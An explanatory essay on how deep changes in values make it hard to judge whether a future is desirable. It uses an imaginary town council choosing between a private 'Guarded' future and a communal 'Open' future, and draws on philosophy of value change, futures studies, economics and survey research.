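# How deep value change makes it difficult to judge whether a future is desirable

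## By whose values is a future desirable?

The desirability of a future is how good it would be to bring that future about. People judge it by what they value now, but the people who will live in that future may value other things. Laws, buildings and debts outlast the people who decide on them, so decisions based on one generation's values often affect people who hold different ones. Philosophers and researchers in futures studies, the academic field that works out and compares possible futures, discuss whose values should count in such cases. They disagree on whether the question has a single answer or only answers relative to particular sets of values.

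An imaginary town council has to choose between two plans for building and running its town over the next few generations. The first plan, the Guarded future, protects private life. Doors lock, medical and financial records stay closed, and neighbours help when asked. Under the second plan, the Open future, the townspeople give up private life for constant mutual care. Everybody knows who is ill, short of money or not eating, and somebody always comes to help. Life in the Open future also changes what people value. Those who grow up there prize being known, and they see a closed door much as the present townspeople see a neighbour who ignores a cry for help. Most of the council would hate to live in the Open future, but their great-grandchildren would not if they grew up there.

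### Values, standards and standpoints

A value is something that a person or a society treats as worth having, protecting or promoting, such as privacy or fairness. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz (2022), in *Understanding values*, lists several features that all values share, and some of them explain how people can apply values to a future. Values apply across situations, so a person who cares about privacy can extend that concern to a town that does not exist yet. People use values to judge what is good or bad, justified or illegitimate. They also rank their values, and because almost any action involves more than one, the trade-off among them guides what people do. Schwartz adds that people rarely notice this until two values they cherish conflict. The council is in that position because it values both privacy and care and has to compromise one of them.

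A value system is a set of values, their relative weights, and the concepts people use to express them. In *Axiological Futurism*, John Danaher (2021) describes in more detail what makes up an axiology, or theory of what is good and bad. It includes a list of goods and bads, a view of who deserves moral concern, a ranking of all these by importance, and an attitude towards what is valuable, such as maximising or protecting it. Two towns that both rank care first could still differ in attitude, if one tries to produce as much care as possible while the other only forbids neglect.

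People also need evaluative standards, which are rules or tests for telling whether a thing is good. These standards include what people accept as a reason. The council might test a proposal by asking whether a resident could refuse it, while people in the Open future might ask whether it would leave anyone alone. *Understanding Technology-Induced Value Change* (Van de Poel and Kudina, 2022) draws on the philosopher John Dewey and describes values themselves as evaluative devices, which people carry over from earlier experience and partly share with the rest of their society. If that is right, we can expect people with very different experience to use different devices to judge the same town.

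A person's standpoint is the value system from which they make a judgement. Phrases like "the standpoint of future people" simplify a lot, partly because future people will disagree among themselves, and partly because the values that individuals personally hold can differ from those that their society expects them to respect. Ibo van de Poel draws this distinction in *Understanding value change* (2022). He cites the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri on female genital cutting in countries such as Sudan, Djibouti and Burkina Faso, where the practice is widespread even though surveys find low personal approval of it. Each person may go along with it because they believe everyone else approves. Similarly, each resident of the Open future could privately want a lock on the door. Anyone who wants to defer to "their values" would have to specify whether that means what the residents privately want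 or the values their society expects them to respect.

### Possible, likely and desirable

Futures researchers have long sorted futures into the possible, the probable and the preferable. Joseph Voros (2017), in *The Futures Cone, use and history*, cites work by Amara from 1974 for this division and sets out a finer one. Possible futures may depend on knowledge that nobody has yet. Plausible futures fit the present understanding of how the world works, and probable futures follow from current trends. Preferable futures are those that people think ought to happen, and they can belong to any of the other classes, including futures that most people consider ridiculous.

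The Moon landing is Voros's standard example. According to his *A primer on Futures Studies, foresight and the use of scenarios*, it was President Kennedy's preferred future in 1961, when it was possible but not yet plausible because the necessary knowledge did not exist. Researchers and engineers developed that knowledge during the 1960s, which made the landing plausible and then probable, and it happened in 1969. Their success did not settle whether Kennedy was right to prefer this future. Someone who thought in 1961 that the money should go to housing could have held the same opinion after every successful test flight.

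Voros treats all these classes, including estimates of probability, as judgements that people make from the present, but these judgements can go wrong in different ways. If the council believes that nobody would keep to the rules of the Open future, a trial in one street could show that it is mistaken. It is much less clear what a trial could show about whether the Open future would be good. The philosopher Veli Virmajoki, of the Finland Futures Research Centre in Turku, asked in a blog post, *All Along the Watchtower. On the Relationship between Philosophy and Futures Studies* (2021), how methods for mapping possible futures could ever decide which of them are desirable, since that would mean getting an "ought" from an "is".

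### Virmajoki's dilemma

In a later article, *The shining* (2026), Virmajoki asks what "desirable future" should mean, and finds that both obvious answers run into trouble.

A "desirable future" could mean one that is desirable by the values of people alive today. Researchers can study those values through interviews and workshops. But values change, and Virmajoki finds it "a bit arrogant" to say that the values of the present are what matters in the future. The term could instead mean a future that is desirable by the values of the people who will live in it. This avoids the arrogance, but researchers can no longer use those methods because "we cannot ask the future generations anything".

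The dilemma arises in only some kinds of futures research. In an earlier post, *Future of Values. Some reflections* (2021), Virmajoki distinguishes research that aims at knowledge from research that aims at action. People who study the future to understand it can follow their own interests, as scientists in every field do, and later scholars will follow theirs. The dilemma arises when someone wants to use the results to shape the future, as the council does. He writes that present values can show what would be desirable for present people, but that it is unclear how that connects with what will be desirable later.

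A person who holds a value normally thinks it is a good one, and Virmajoki accepts that such a person will, at first sight, conclude that preserving it is desirable. Judging anything in this sense involves using one's own values, so the charge that doing so is arrogant needs a further premise. Danaher provides one when he notes that nothing guarantees that the current moral outlook is correct. For a very long time, most societies took it as settled that slaves and women were morally inferior to property-owning men, and people today may hold views that will look as bad.

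That is a good reason for present people to be less sure of themselves, but it does not show that they should adopt the values of their descendants, who can be wrong too. The TSElosophers (2022), a reading group in Turku that included Virmajoki, draw a stronger conclusion than the premise supports in their discussion of Danaher's article. They write that if values change, the values and needs of future generations determine whether a future is desirable, and they warn that today's vision of a good future may sound unacceptable to later generations. The warning is reasonable, since people in the Open future would probably find the council's concern for locked doors cold and a little sad, while the council finds their way of life suffocating. But each reaction is only evidence of what that side values. Judging the Open future from these reactions would require assuming that one of them carries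 more authority, which is the point in dispute.

In 2026, Virmajoki proposed choosing the definition of "desirable future" that serves the research best, rather than looking for the term's true meaning. Philosophers call this conceptual engineering. It is sensible for a research team, which can define desirability by today's values, and say so, if it wants to record what today's citizens hope for. It is less useful to the council. Whichever definition the council chooses, it must still decide whether to build the town that is desirable in that sense, and its members will disagree about that for the same reasons as before.

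### The case for studying future values

If present values are an uncertain guide, it is reasonable to study the values that may replace them, an inquiry Danaher calls axiological futurism. He argues that people who study the risks of the future, from climate change to superintelligent AI, often expect great technological change but little change in values. They ask how the things they care about will fare in a transformed world, and assume that its people will care about the same things. Danaher calls this an "impoverished axiological imagination", though he names exceptions, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A council with this habit would picture the Open future as a town full of people like themselves, miserable under the constant attention of their neighbours, and would overlook the change in values that makes the case hard to judge.

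Danaher thinks the inquiry is worthwhile whatever one believes about morality. People who doubt present values may hope to learn where moral progress lies, while people who are certain of them should want to know how they might change, if only to protect them. Even someone who believes in a timeless moral truth has to admit that people's awareness of it has varied, and that one abstract value can take different concrete forms. People once understood privacy, for example, mainly in physical terms and later in terms of information, as Jeroen Hopster points out in *Future value change* (2022), a reply to Danaher.

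Danaher distinguishes descriptive axiological futurism, which studies how values will or could change, from normative axiological futurism, which studies how they should. Van de Poel makes the same distinction for the study of value change in general and holds that the two tasks are relatively independent. His main example is the contraceptive pill and its alleged effect on sexual morality. A sociologist could trace how individuals responded to the new situation and so fully explain how the pill changed what people in the Netherlands thought about sex. A reader could accept that explanation and still ask whether the change was an improvement.

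Danaher considers an objection that bears on this division. People's moral outlook shapes what they can see as valuable, and psychologists have found that readers resist imagining worlds in which a different morality holds, so perhaps nobody can really think about future values. Danaher answers that historians and anthropologists often explore outlooks they don't share. A historian of science, for example, can work out what it was like to believe in phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off, without believing in it. This answer is convincing for description, but Danaher concedes that the objection has more force against the normative inquiry, because people may be unable to feel any attachment to values so far from their own. He suggests that they might form such an attachment by taking a value they already have to its logical extreme, for example by caring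 about all sentient life equally. A council member might come some way towards the Open future like this, starting from ordinary concern for her neighbours. It is harder to say whether she would then be judging the Open future by its own values or only by an extended version of hers.

### What a perfect forecast would leave open

It is difficult to predict what future people will value, and it would still be difficult to evaluate a future if we knew their values. These two problems are easily confused.

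Hopster argues that value change is harder to predict than the climate because it depends more on historical accident. He advises researchers to look for realistic possibilities, meaning those supported by some positive evidence, such as a known mechanism or a historical precedent. Danaher likewise aims at a range of scenarios rather than precise forecasts. But suppose the council receives a report, which it knows to be correct, on what every resident will value in each of the two futures. Residents of the Guarded future will value their privacy and be horrified by the other plan, while residents of the Open future will value being known and pity anyone who has to live behind a locked door.

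The report removes at least the practical half of Virmajoki's dilemma, because the council has future people's answers and no longer needs to ask them. But the council still cannot work out from those answers which town to build. The inhabitants of each future approve of it, and who those inhabitants will be depends on what the council decides.

The gap would remain even if the council had no influence over future values. Suppose the council learned from the report that the town's great-grandchildren will take pleasure in humiliating strangers, whatever anyone does now. It would then know for certain that they would welcome a public square built for that purpose, but few people would conclude that building it is desirable. Anyone who did would be relying on the principle that future people's approval makes a future good, which no forecast contains, and anyone who disagreed would be relying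 on a different principle. Refusing is less obviously right in milder cases. If the report predicted that the great-grandchildren will love brass bands, building them a bandstand would seem kind, even if the council couldn't stand the noise. The forecasts are equally good in both cases, so they can't explain why the bandstand seems desirable and the square doesn't.

Methods that researchers propose for practical use have the same gap. When the purpose is to guide decisions, Hopster recommends starting with the value changes that would do particular harm, for example by defeating the moral aims of a technology's design, and then checking which of them are realistic. This is useful advice for engineers, but anyone who follows it judges harm by the design's present aims, and so has already chosen a standpoint. By those aims, the loss of privacy in the Open future is a risk to guard against,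 though people who had grown up there might consider the survival of privacy to be the risk.

Virmajoki reached a similar conclusion in 2021 by considering how scenarios are written. He argues that values cannot be added to a scenario at the end, because what people value shapes the rest of their world. A future in which everyone greatly admires science but nobody funds it makes no sense, because such people would fund it. An Open future full of people who prize secrecy fails for the same reason, because they would soon make it less open. Researchers should therefore write scenarios in which values and circumstances match. Many such scenarios are possible, including the Guarded and Open futures, and Virmajoki sees nothing in the method that favours one over another. He concludes that present people have to decide now what kind of future is ethically tenable, and that knowing future values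 does not settle the question.

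## What separates a shallow change of values from a deep one?

The council had little trouble with great-grandchildren who love brass bands, but a lot with great-grandchildren who enjoy humiliating strangers. Both groups value something the present townspeople don't. But the townspeople already think it good for people to have music they enjoy, which gives them a reason to accept the bandstand, and they have no similar reason to accept the humiliation of strangers in the square.

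A change of values is shallow if people could follow it using evaluative standards they already accept, once they knew the new circumstances. It is deep if it alters ultimate values, evaluative concepts or the standards by which people assess values. This is a working definition, because philosophers have not agreed on one. *Recent Work on Moral Revolutions* (Klenk, O'Neill and colleagues, 2022) surveyed two decades of philosophical writing on radical moral change and found that depth, radicality and fundamentality recur, but that authors differ substantially in what they mean by these terms.

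Neighbouring fields use similar language. Environmental philosophers contrast shallow with deep ecology, and Robin Attfield reports that for one critic, Richard Sylvan, the two differ in their theory of value. Some futures researchers use Causal Layered Analysis, which Virmajoki describes as moving down from visible events through social causes and worldviews to myths and metaphors. Neither scheme is about whether people could follow a change from their present point of view.

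People can follow a change of values, in this sense, if they can see by their own standards why people in the new circumstances would be right to judge as they do. In a 2021 post on the University of Turku's blog, Virmajoki gives the example of scientists who value simple explanations, partly because human minds are limited and scientists want to cope effectively with the phenomena they study. If computers become far more powerful and the main problems far more complex, scientists may come to prefer complicated models that predict accurately. A scientist today can follow that change because she already accepts the principle behind it.

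Virmajoki takes his method from reflective equilibrium, in which people look for principles that account for their considered judgements, then adjust the principles or the judgements until they fit. In his example, the principle stays and a judgement changes. He points out that principles also have to change when enough judgements do, since the principles exist to capture those judgements. A long run of shallow changes could therefore lead to a deep one.

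### Five levels of change

In the shallowest changes, people change how they apply a value they already hold. Van Der Weij, Steinert and colleagues (2023) mention the European Union's ban on battery cages for hens in *Value Change and Technological Design*. Lawmakers translated animal welfare into new housing requirements, which doesn't mean that anyone had begun to care about animal welfare or to rank it higher. Similarly, engineers designed wind turbines mainly for sustainability until studies found that the noise could harm the health of people living nearby. Health then became relevant to turbine design, though people had valued it all along.

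People can also change how much weight they give each value while keeping the same list of values. Car designers, for example, at first concentrated on protecting drivers and passengers, then gradually gave more importance to protecting cyclists and pedestrians. The psychologist Schwartz thinks that all value change works this way. According to van de Poel, Schwartz's theory contains ten basic values that all humans share, so people can rank them differently but cannot acquire new ones. *The Structure of Value Change*, a paper by a group of psychologists including Geoffrey Soutar, proposes that when a person comes to care more about one value, they tend to care less about the values that conflict with it, and vice versa.

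Changes in how much weight people give their values fall between shallow and deep, because someone with the old priorities would see a reason for some of these changes but not others. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart, as summarised by van de Poel, holds that virtually everyone values freedom and autonomy but puts material sustenance and physical security first when these are scarce. A hungry person can understand why her well-fed grandchildren care more about self-expression, and might expect to do the same in their place. If they were just as hungry and still put self-expression first, her own priorities would give her no reason to agree with them.

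Ultimate values are those that people hold for their own sake. *A Pluralistic Model of Technology-Driven Value Change* (Nickel, 2025) discusses the move from a set of values that included chastity and fidelity to one that included sexual freedom and expression, with the contraceptive pill among the causes. Two women in 1950 might both have valued chastity, but for different reasons. The first valued it because sex outside marriage so often led to unwanted pregnancy. If she had learned that a reliable pill was coming, she could have seen why her granddaughters would live differently. The second thought chastity good in itself, so no fact about contraception would have changed her mind. The change was shallow for the first woman and deep for the second, because only the second held chastity as an ultimate value.

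Nickel also cites the anthropologist Joel Robbins on the Urapmin, a society of about 400 people in Papua New Guinea. Christianity introduced individualism as a high-level value, which conflicted with the value the Urapmin placed on relationships. People became confused about even ordinary matters, such as how to share communal tasks.

A value can be new without being ultimate. Van de Poel and Kudina treat sustainability as a value without a predecessor, which emerged around the 1980s as people tried to deal with the tension between economic development and the environment. But someone who wants sustainable farming so that her grandchildren can eat derives that value from a much older concern, so she could easily explain it to her own grandmother.

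Evaluative concepts are the terms in which people state their values, and a wider use of an existing concept is easy to mistake for a new one. When people tried out Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a built-in computer, some felt uncomfortable eating with a person who wore it, even when it recorded nothing. They found that privacy had a spatial side, which the usual talk of personal information left out. Van de Poel and Kudina say this reinterpretation remained local. A person who already valued privacy could accept it without learning a new concept.

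Brain death is a better candidate for deep change. Van de Poel cites the claim that mechanical ventilators and transplant medicine led to the introduction of the concept, which changed how people treat the dead and the nearly dead. A doctor in 1930 would have said that a patient with a beating heart was alive and that removing the heart would kill him. She could learn everything about ventilators and still say so. To agree with a transplant surgeon, she would also have to accept a different account of what death is.

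Finally, people can change the standards by which they settle disputes about value. *Pistols, pills, pork and ploughs* (Hopster, Arora and colleagues, 2022) describes how aristocratic men in early modern Europe fought duels to protect their honour after an insult or an accusation of theft. Most people now would say that a pistol shot has no bearing on whether a man is a thief or deserves respect. Many people made moral arguments against duelling in its heyday, but it continued, perhaps because gentlemen did not accept such arguments as reasons in matters of honour.

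The decline of duelling in Britain was partly a shallow change. On the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's account, which Hopster and colleagues discuss, duelling declined partly because businessmen and tradesmen took it up, so it no longer served to defend a gentleman's honour. A duellist of the previous century could have understood this reason without revising his idea of honour. The change was deep only to the extent that people also revised what honour was, or stopped letting it decide such matters.

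### How other typologies divide the same changes

Van de Poel proposed a taxonomy of value change in *Design for value change* (2018), and he and his co-authors illustrate five types in the 2023 article. A new value can emerge, or an existing value can become relevant to a technology. A value's priority, meaning, or specification (its translation into design requirements) can also change. These types help engineers work out what to redesign, but they don't rank changes by depth, and none of them covers a change in what people accept as a reason.

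Van Der Weij and colleagues also note that how a change is classified depends partly on how abstractly somebody describes the value, which affects the five levels as well. If "the safety of passengers" and "the safety of pedestrians" are two values, car designers changed the weights they gave them, but if safety is a single value, they only changed how they specified it. Whether earlier designers could have followed the change depends less on wording. They probably could have, since people already knew that being run over was harmful.

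Nickel wants to revive a typology from a 1967 article by the philosopher Nicholas Rescher. In it, people can acquire or abandon values, spread them differently through society, rescale them against each other, or extend them to new things. The last category, "restandardization", is a change in the scale on which people assess how well they have achieved a value. This kind of change can be quite shallow. A town that once considered two burglaries a year safe and now wants none has raised its standard, but its residents could still settle an argument about safety by counting burglaries.

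Robert Baker, a philosopher who studies the history of medical ethics, divides moral change into drift, reform and revolution. Klenk and colleagues explain that he separates drift from the other two by its cause. Reform and revolution happen because dissidents set out to alter their community's sense of morality, while drift happens without any such effort. Reform and revolution differ from each other in something closer to depth, because a reform stays within a moral paradigm and a revolution replaces it. For Baker, a new paradigm needs new or redefined concepts, and its adherents justify it by different criteria. Drift can also be deep under this scheme, and Baker allows that it can transform a morality. The great-grandchildren in the Open future could lose the concept of a private matter without anyone having campaigned against it.

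The idea of a paradigm comes from Thomas Kuhn's account of scientific revolutions, and applying it to morality is controversial. Palmer and Schagrin objected in 1978 that morality has no counterpart to the anomalies and crises that bring down a scientific theory. Nigel Pleasants, who develops the analogy in *The Structure of Moral Revolutions* (2018), replies that a moral paradigm is the everyday practice ordinary people share and need not resemble a research programme. Even if he is right, it may be hard to say where one everyday practice ends and another begins.

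Kenneth Walden treats the depth of a value change as a matter of degree. He contrasts accretion, in which a person's moral view grows piece by piece, with reconfiguration, in which the framework behind it changes. That framework includes conceptual schemes, rules of inference and standards of coherence, and a change is more revolutionary the more fundamental and pervasive it is. Walden also thinks a new ranking of existing values can be a change of framework, so he would place some changes in the weight given to values nearer the deep end than the car safety example suggests. By contrast, the glossary of IPBES, an intergovernmental body on biodiversity, uses *value change* for both changed values and changed priorities.

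Allen Buchanan and Pleasants disagree most clearly about moral standing, the status of a being whose interests count morally. Buchanan writes that recognizing animals' moral standing was a change "at the deepest levels of morality". Pleasants treats extending a concept to new cases as non-revolutionary if it happens within a paradigm. Which description fits depends on what people believed beforehand. Someone who thought cruelty to humans was wrong because it hurts could extend that thought to dogs by noticing that dogs feel pain. But someone who thought that only rational beings count already knew that dogs feel pain, and would have needed a different view of what gives a being moral standing.

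Philip Kitcher comes closest to the working definition when he suggests that a revolutionary change may not be justifiable from the standpoint people held before it. Appiah's test is instead whether people later look back and ask what they were thinking. Klenk and colleagues point out that people can be baffled by the past without having gained new concepts or criteria. For example, people may be baffled that their grandparents smoked in hospital wards, though their grandparents would have stopped if they had known the smoke was harmful.

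### Speed, numbers and shock

The speed of a change in values does not show how deep it is. A parliament can make a shallow change quickly, for example by banning cages on the basis of a value that everyone already holds, and a deep change in a concept can be too slow for anyone to notice. Writers also disagree about whether a moral revolution has to be fast. Appiah calls it "a large change in a small time", but Baker notes that a community's behaviour may change many generations after a revolutionary idea appears, and Pleasants thinks that revolutionary change is often slow and piecemeal. Klenk and colleagues suggest that both sides may be right about different stages, because people can challenge a moral code for a long time before behaviour changes suddenly.

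The depth of a change in values does not depend on how many people change. Dan Lowe's definition of a moral revolution requires a substantial majority of a society or subculture to change, but Walden applies the idea to individuals. Someone who joins a monastery may change her ultimate values while her neighbours keep theirs. Nearly everyone can also adopt a new practice without valuing it. Nickel gives the example of Scandinavians replacing the formal pronoun "Ni" with the informal "Du". Some who preferred formality may have used "Du" because they could no longer talk naturally without it.

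A society can acquire new values without any individual giving up an old one. Nickel calls this emergent value change. He imagines Jones, a teenager in Sacramento in the 1990s, who discovers the internet and comes to value open access and playful company online, while his parents do not understand computers. Jones has nothing to unlearn because he has never done anything comparable. The Open future could arise in much the same way. If the people who valued privacy had died and their grandchildren had grown up with different values, the council would find no moment when people stopped valuing privacy.

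Shock is an equally poor measure of depth. If an epidemic forced the town to burn its dead in a common pit, people who cherished funerals would be appalled, but most of them would agree that it had to happen. A deep change, meanwhile, can be hard to see. Suppose that over eighty years the word "private" came to mean "neglected", while the houses, streets and daily routines stayed the same. A visitor from the present might notice only that people used the word in an odd tone.

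### The economists' challenge

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker proposed treating tastes as stable over time and similar between people, and explaining changes in behaviour by changes in prices, incomes, information and skills instead. If this always worked, it would cast doubt on the idea of deep change, because people would still want the same basic things and would only be pursuing them under different conditions.

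Stigler and Becker's best-known example is a person who listens to more good music every year and seems to acquire a taste for it. They assume that she wants music appreciation and produces it from listening time and skill. Her utility is U(M, Z), where M is music appreciation and Z is everything else she enjoys, and M depends on her listening time t and her stock of skill S. Listening builds up S, so each later hour yields more appreciation, and the effective price of appreciation falls. She may then listen more, although the function U has not changed.

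We can describe the Open future in the same terms. People who grow up there have practised being known since childhood, so an hour of company comforts them more than it would comfort a member of the council. Privacy is hard for them to get, because a person who wants an evening alone has to explain herself to everyone on her street. Perhaps the townspeople and their great-grandchildren share one U, and the council only has to work out which town satisfies it better.

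A good way to test a claim of deep change is to check first, as the economists do, whether prices, information or skills changed, as they often have. The woman who valued chastity only as a protection against pregnancy fits Stigler and Becker's account, and so does Inglehart's hungry grandmother. But an economist can always posit a more abstract taste that stayed the same. If the council learns that both towns want "comfort", it still knows very little about whether a locked door or a constant visitor is the better kind.

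Richard Bradley examined the thesis in *Becker's Thesis and Three Models of Preference Change* (2009). In the simplest model, a person learns something for certain and revises her preferences accordingly. Someone who learns that a café has closed and now prefers to eat at home fits this model. In the second, experience shifts her degrees of belief without making her certain of anything. Her fundamental desires stay fixed in both models, so every new preference comes from a new belief about the world. The third model lets those desires change too. A person who comes to care about strangers after years of indifference may have learned no new fact that would explain the change given her old desires. Saying that she must have had the concern all along assumes what Stigler and Becker need to show.

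*Shifting Values* (2016) discusses a related objection from the economist Albert Hirschman. People form preferences about their own preferences, and Hirschman regards a change of taste that follows from such reflection as a change of values, not simply a response to changed prices. For example, a smoker may wish he did not want cigarettes, regardless of their price.

The philosopher Agnes Callard and the economist Robin Hanson disagree along similar lines in *Can We Change Values?*, an episode of their podcast Minds Almost Meeting. Callard imagines that she loves buying dresses but also wants space in her bedroom. Hanson suggests that in decision theory, buying many clothes would be a strategy, not a value. Callard thinks she can't work out which desire to give up just by seeing that they conflict, because she still has to decide which is fundamental to her. Hanson's description helps if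 both desires serve some further aim, but if they don't, she still has to choose between them even after calling one a strategy.

A further problem is that Stigler and Becker offer explanations, while the definition of shallow change concerns reasons. Suppose an economist proved that the pill changed sexual morality by making sex outside marriage less risky. The woman who thought chastity good in itself could accept this explanation and still have no reason, by her own standards, to agree with her granddaughters.

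### Scoring the two towns

Suppose the council has allowed for all differences in prices, information and skills, and scores each town from 0 to 10 for privacy and for care. People in the Open future agree with all four scores. Each side then multiplies each score by the weight it gives that value and adds up the results for each town.

| | Privacy | Care | Total with present weights (privacy 0.6, care 0.4) | Total with Open weights (privacy 0.3, care 0.7) |
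|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded future | 8 | 4 | 6.4 | 5.2 |
| Open future | 2 | 9 | 4.8 | 6.9 |

The Guarded future wins under present weights and loses under the weights of the Open future. The verdict reverses when the weight of privacy falls below 5/11, or about 0.45. Both groups understand what the other values, since the present townspeople know what it is like to be looked after and the people in the Open future know why someone would want privacy. The council can calculate the result under either set of weights, but nothing in the table determines which set it should use.

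A shallow change would alter the scores instead. If a trial showed that residents of the Open future could keep their letters and medical records private without any loss of care, the council might raise that town's privacy score from 2 to 5. By the present weights, the Open future would then total 6.6 to the Guarded future's 6.4, so the council would come to prefer it without changing its values.

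A difference in standards affects the method itself. The council might refuse to add up a town's scores at all if it scores below 3 for privacy, because its residents could not refuse anything. People in the Open future might reject any town that scores below 5 for care, because it leaves somebody alone. The council's rule then excludes the Open future and the other rule excludes the Guarded future, whatever the weights.

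Suppose people in the Open future also value a third thing, which the present townspeople have no word for and no way to score. They give it a weight of 0.4, with 0.4 for care and 0.2 for privacy. The Guarded future then totals 3.2 plus 0.4 times its unknown score, and the Open future totals 4.0 plus 0.4 times its own. Each unknown score could be anything from 0 to 10, so the council can't calculate either total or tell which is higher.

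The council could leave the third value out, but that has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero, and the council has no grounds for calling it worthless. It could also copy the scores that people in the Open future would give, say 1 for the Guarded future and 9 for their own. The totals would then be 3.6 and 7.6, but the council could not check either score or explain to the town what the Open future had so much of.

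## How much do values change, and how well do people foresee it?

The council could not score the Open future for a value it had no word for, and survey researchers have a similar difficulty. They measure value change by asking the same questions year after year, which records new answers but leaves out any value nobody had thought of when they wrote the questions. Their findings therefore mostly concern the shallower levels of change, in which people apply or rank familiar values differently.

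### Forty years of survey answers

The World Values Survey has covered more than 100 countries in seven rounds since 1981. Social scientists disagreed about what it would show. Modernisation theorists expected globalisation and the end of the Cold War to spread the individualist values of Western democracies around the world. The political scientist Samuel Huntington expected old divisions of religion and language to return.

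In *Worldwide divergence of values*, Jackson and Medvedev (2024) tested such predictions on the answers of 406,185 people from the 76 countries with data from more than one round. For each of the 40 questions about values that appeared in every round, they converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 1 and averaged them by country. The standard deviation of these averages grew over time on 27 of the 40 questions, which means countries moved apart. It grew by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable and by 42% on whether obedience is an important quality in a child.

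Some countries' values moved in opposite directions. Between each country's first and most recent surveys, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality in children fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan. Other countries' values moved in the same direction at different speeds. Between 2000 and 2020, income per head rose from about $25,000 to about $50,000 in both Canada and Hong Kong. Over that time, the average rating of homosexuality as justifiable rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada, but only from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong.

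Different speeds of change may also explain why another analysis of the same survey seems to point more towards convergence. According to the review *Cultures and Persons*, the political scientist Christian Welzel found that emancipative values, which favour individual freedom over obedience to the group, rose in almost every nation he sampled. They rose fastest in knowledge economies, and countries that move in the same direction at different speeds can end up further apart. However, Jackson and Medvedev found that on the seven questions where answers diverged most, average answers in Asia and Africa hardly moved.

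The divergence may not continue. Most of it took place in the first five rounds, and neighbouring countries became more alike even as values diverged worldwide. Jackson and Medvedev also checked whether a change in which countries took part could explain the divergence. Among 33 countries with data for the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s, values were more distinctive in both later decades than in the 1990s, but their distinctiveness did not differ significantly between the 2000s and the 2010s. They limit their claim to the 40 questions and accept that a different set could give a different result.

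Even so, it has become harder to judge a future "by present values". An Australian council and a Pakistani council would probably disagree today about whether a future full of obedient children is desirable, even if nobody's values changed any further.

We also can't learn much from the survey about how deep the changes were. For example, Australians' average rating of how justifiable divorce is rose from 0.45 to 0.74. As with the two women who valued chastity for different reasons, two Australians could give the interviewer the same new answer even if the change was shallow for one and deep for the other.

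### Changed minds and new generations

A society's average view can change because people change their minds, or because they die and younger people with other views replace them. In 1972, more than 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Three decades later, so few supported one that the organisers of the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American opinion, dropped the question. Kiley and Vaisey (2020) give this example in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* and ask how such changes happen.

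They used panels from 2006 to 2014 in which the same adults answered three times over four years, and they examined 183 items on attitudes and behaviour. Suppose a woman gives a new answer in the second interview. If she has really changed her mind, her second answer should predict her third better than her first does. If she has a settled view and only wavers around it, her two earlier answers should be equally good guides. Kiley and Vaisey put both possibilities into one equation:

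E(y₃) = α + φβy₂ + (1 − φ)βy₁

Here y₁, y₂ and y₃ are a person's three answers, α is a constant, β measures how well the first two answers together predict the third, and φ is the share of that prediction that comes from the second answer. φ equals 0.5 if people only waver around settled views, and it rises towards 1 as lasting changes become more common.

Kiley and Vaisey found no evidence of lasting change on 75 items, about 40% of the total, and most estimates of φ lay between 0.5 and 0.6. They found lasting change in no more than 5% of people on any item. For example, when 2,259 people were asked whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after a rape, 257 changed their answer between the first two interviews. If all 257 had only been wavering, about half, or 129, would have given the new answer again in the third interview. 147 people did, 18 more than expected, and those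 18 are less than 1% of the sample.

Gay rights were an exception. All six items on the subject showed lasting change, in years when President Obama and other leading Democrats came out in favour of same-sex marriage. Public support for legalising marijuana also shifted in those years, but Kiley and Vaisey attribute that mainly to younger people replacing older ones. Where age made a difference, the people still changing were usually under about 30.

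These figures probably understate how much adults change. Careless or mistaken answers look the same as wavering, so they pull φ towards 0.5. If everyone moves the same way at once, the change is counted in α. Four years is also a small part of a life. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023), which draws on six longer-running panels, allows for both a strong influence from early life and continued change in adulthood, and cites growing evidence that people's attitudes and values shift after major transitions. Still, according to *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, sociologists have come to agree that lasting change in most attitudes and values is uncommon in adulthood.

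If they are right, the council should expect to find few people who have lived by both sets of values. Most people who came to love the Open future would have grown up in it, and most who valued locked doors would have died without changing their minds.

Kiley and Vaisey also found a case in which answers changed for a reason that had little to do with values. Of all 183 items, confidence in the leaders of the federal executive branch had the highest φ. The high value came almost entirely from the 2008–2012 panel, in which the president changed between the first two interviews. φ was 0.95 in that panel, compared with 0.57 in the panel that fell entirely within Obama's presidency. Respondents may have judged both presidents by the same standards and reached different verdicts.

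Values can also change without the survey showing it. If the meaning of "private" slowly changed, the townspeople could keep telling surveyors that they respect each other's private matters, and the chart would stay flat.

### Predicting one's own values

People may be poor at predicting changes in their own values. In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) recruited 2,717 adults aged 18 to 68 through the website of a French television programme and asked them to rate the importance of ten values from Schwartz's list, such as security and hedonism. Some participants also gave the ratings they would have given ten years earlier, and the others gave the ratings they expected to give ten years later.

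The psychologists then compared the predictions of people at each age with the memories of people ten years older. For example, they compared how much 18-year-olds expected to change by 28 with how much 28-year-olds thought they had changed since 18. People expected less change than those ten years older remembered. The gap was larger for values than for personality, with regression coefficients of −0.46 and −0.14 respectively. It narrowed with age, but people over 50 still showed it. The study used a fixed list of ten values, so the comparison covers only changes in how much weight people gave to those values.

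Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, a commentary for the British Psychological Society, objected that nobody had followed the participants to see how much they changed. Perhaps the younger people predicted correctly and the older people exaggerated how different they used to be. Quoidbach and colleagues had tried to rule this out for personality, using data from a separate study that tested 3,808 adults twice, about ten years apart. The correlation between the two tests was 0.52, almost the same as the 0.51 between their own participants' current and remembered personalities. The correlation between current and predicted personalities was 0.65, which means that people expected less change than was typical. But Jarrett pointed out that they made no such check for values.

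He also raised a problem that arises when people expect to change but don't know in which direction. A man might rate security at 6 out of 10 and think that in ten years he is equally likely to rate it at 4 or 8. If a psychologist asks him to predict his rating as a single number, 6 is a sensible answer. The psychologist would then record that the man expects no change, although he is certain his rating will change by two points.

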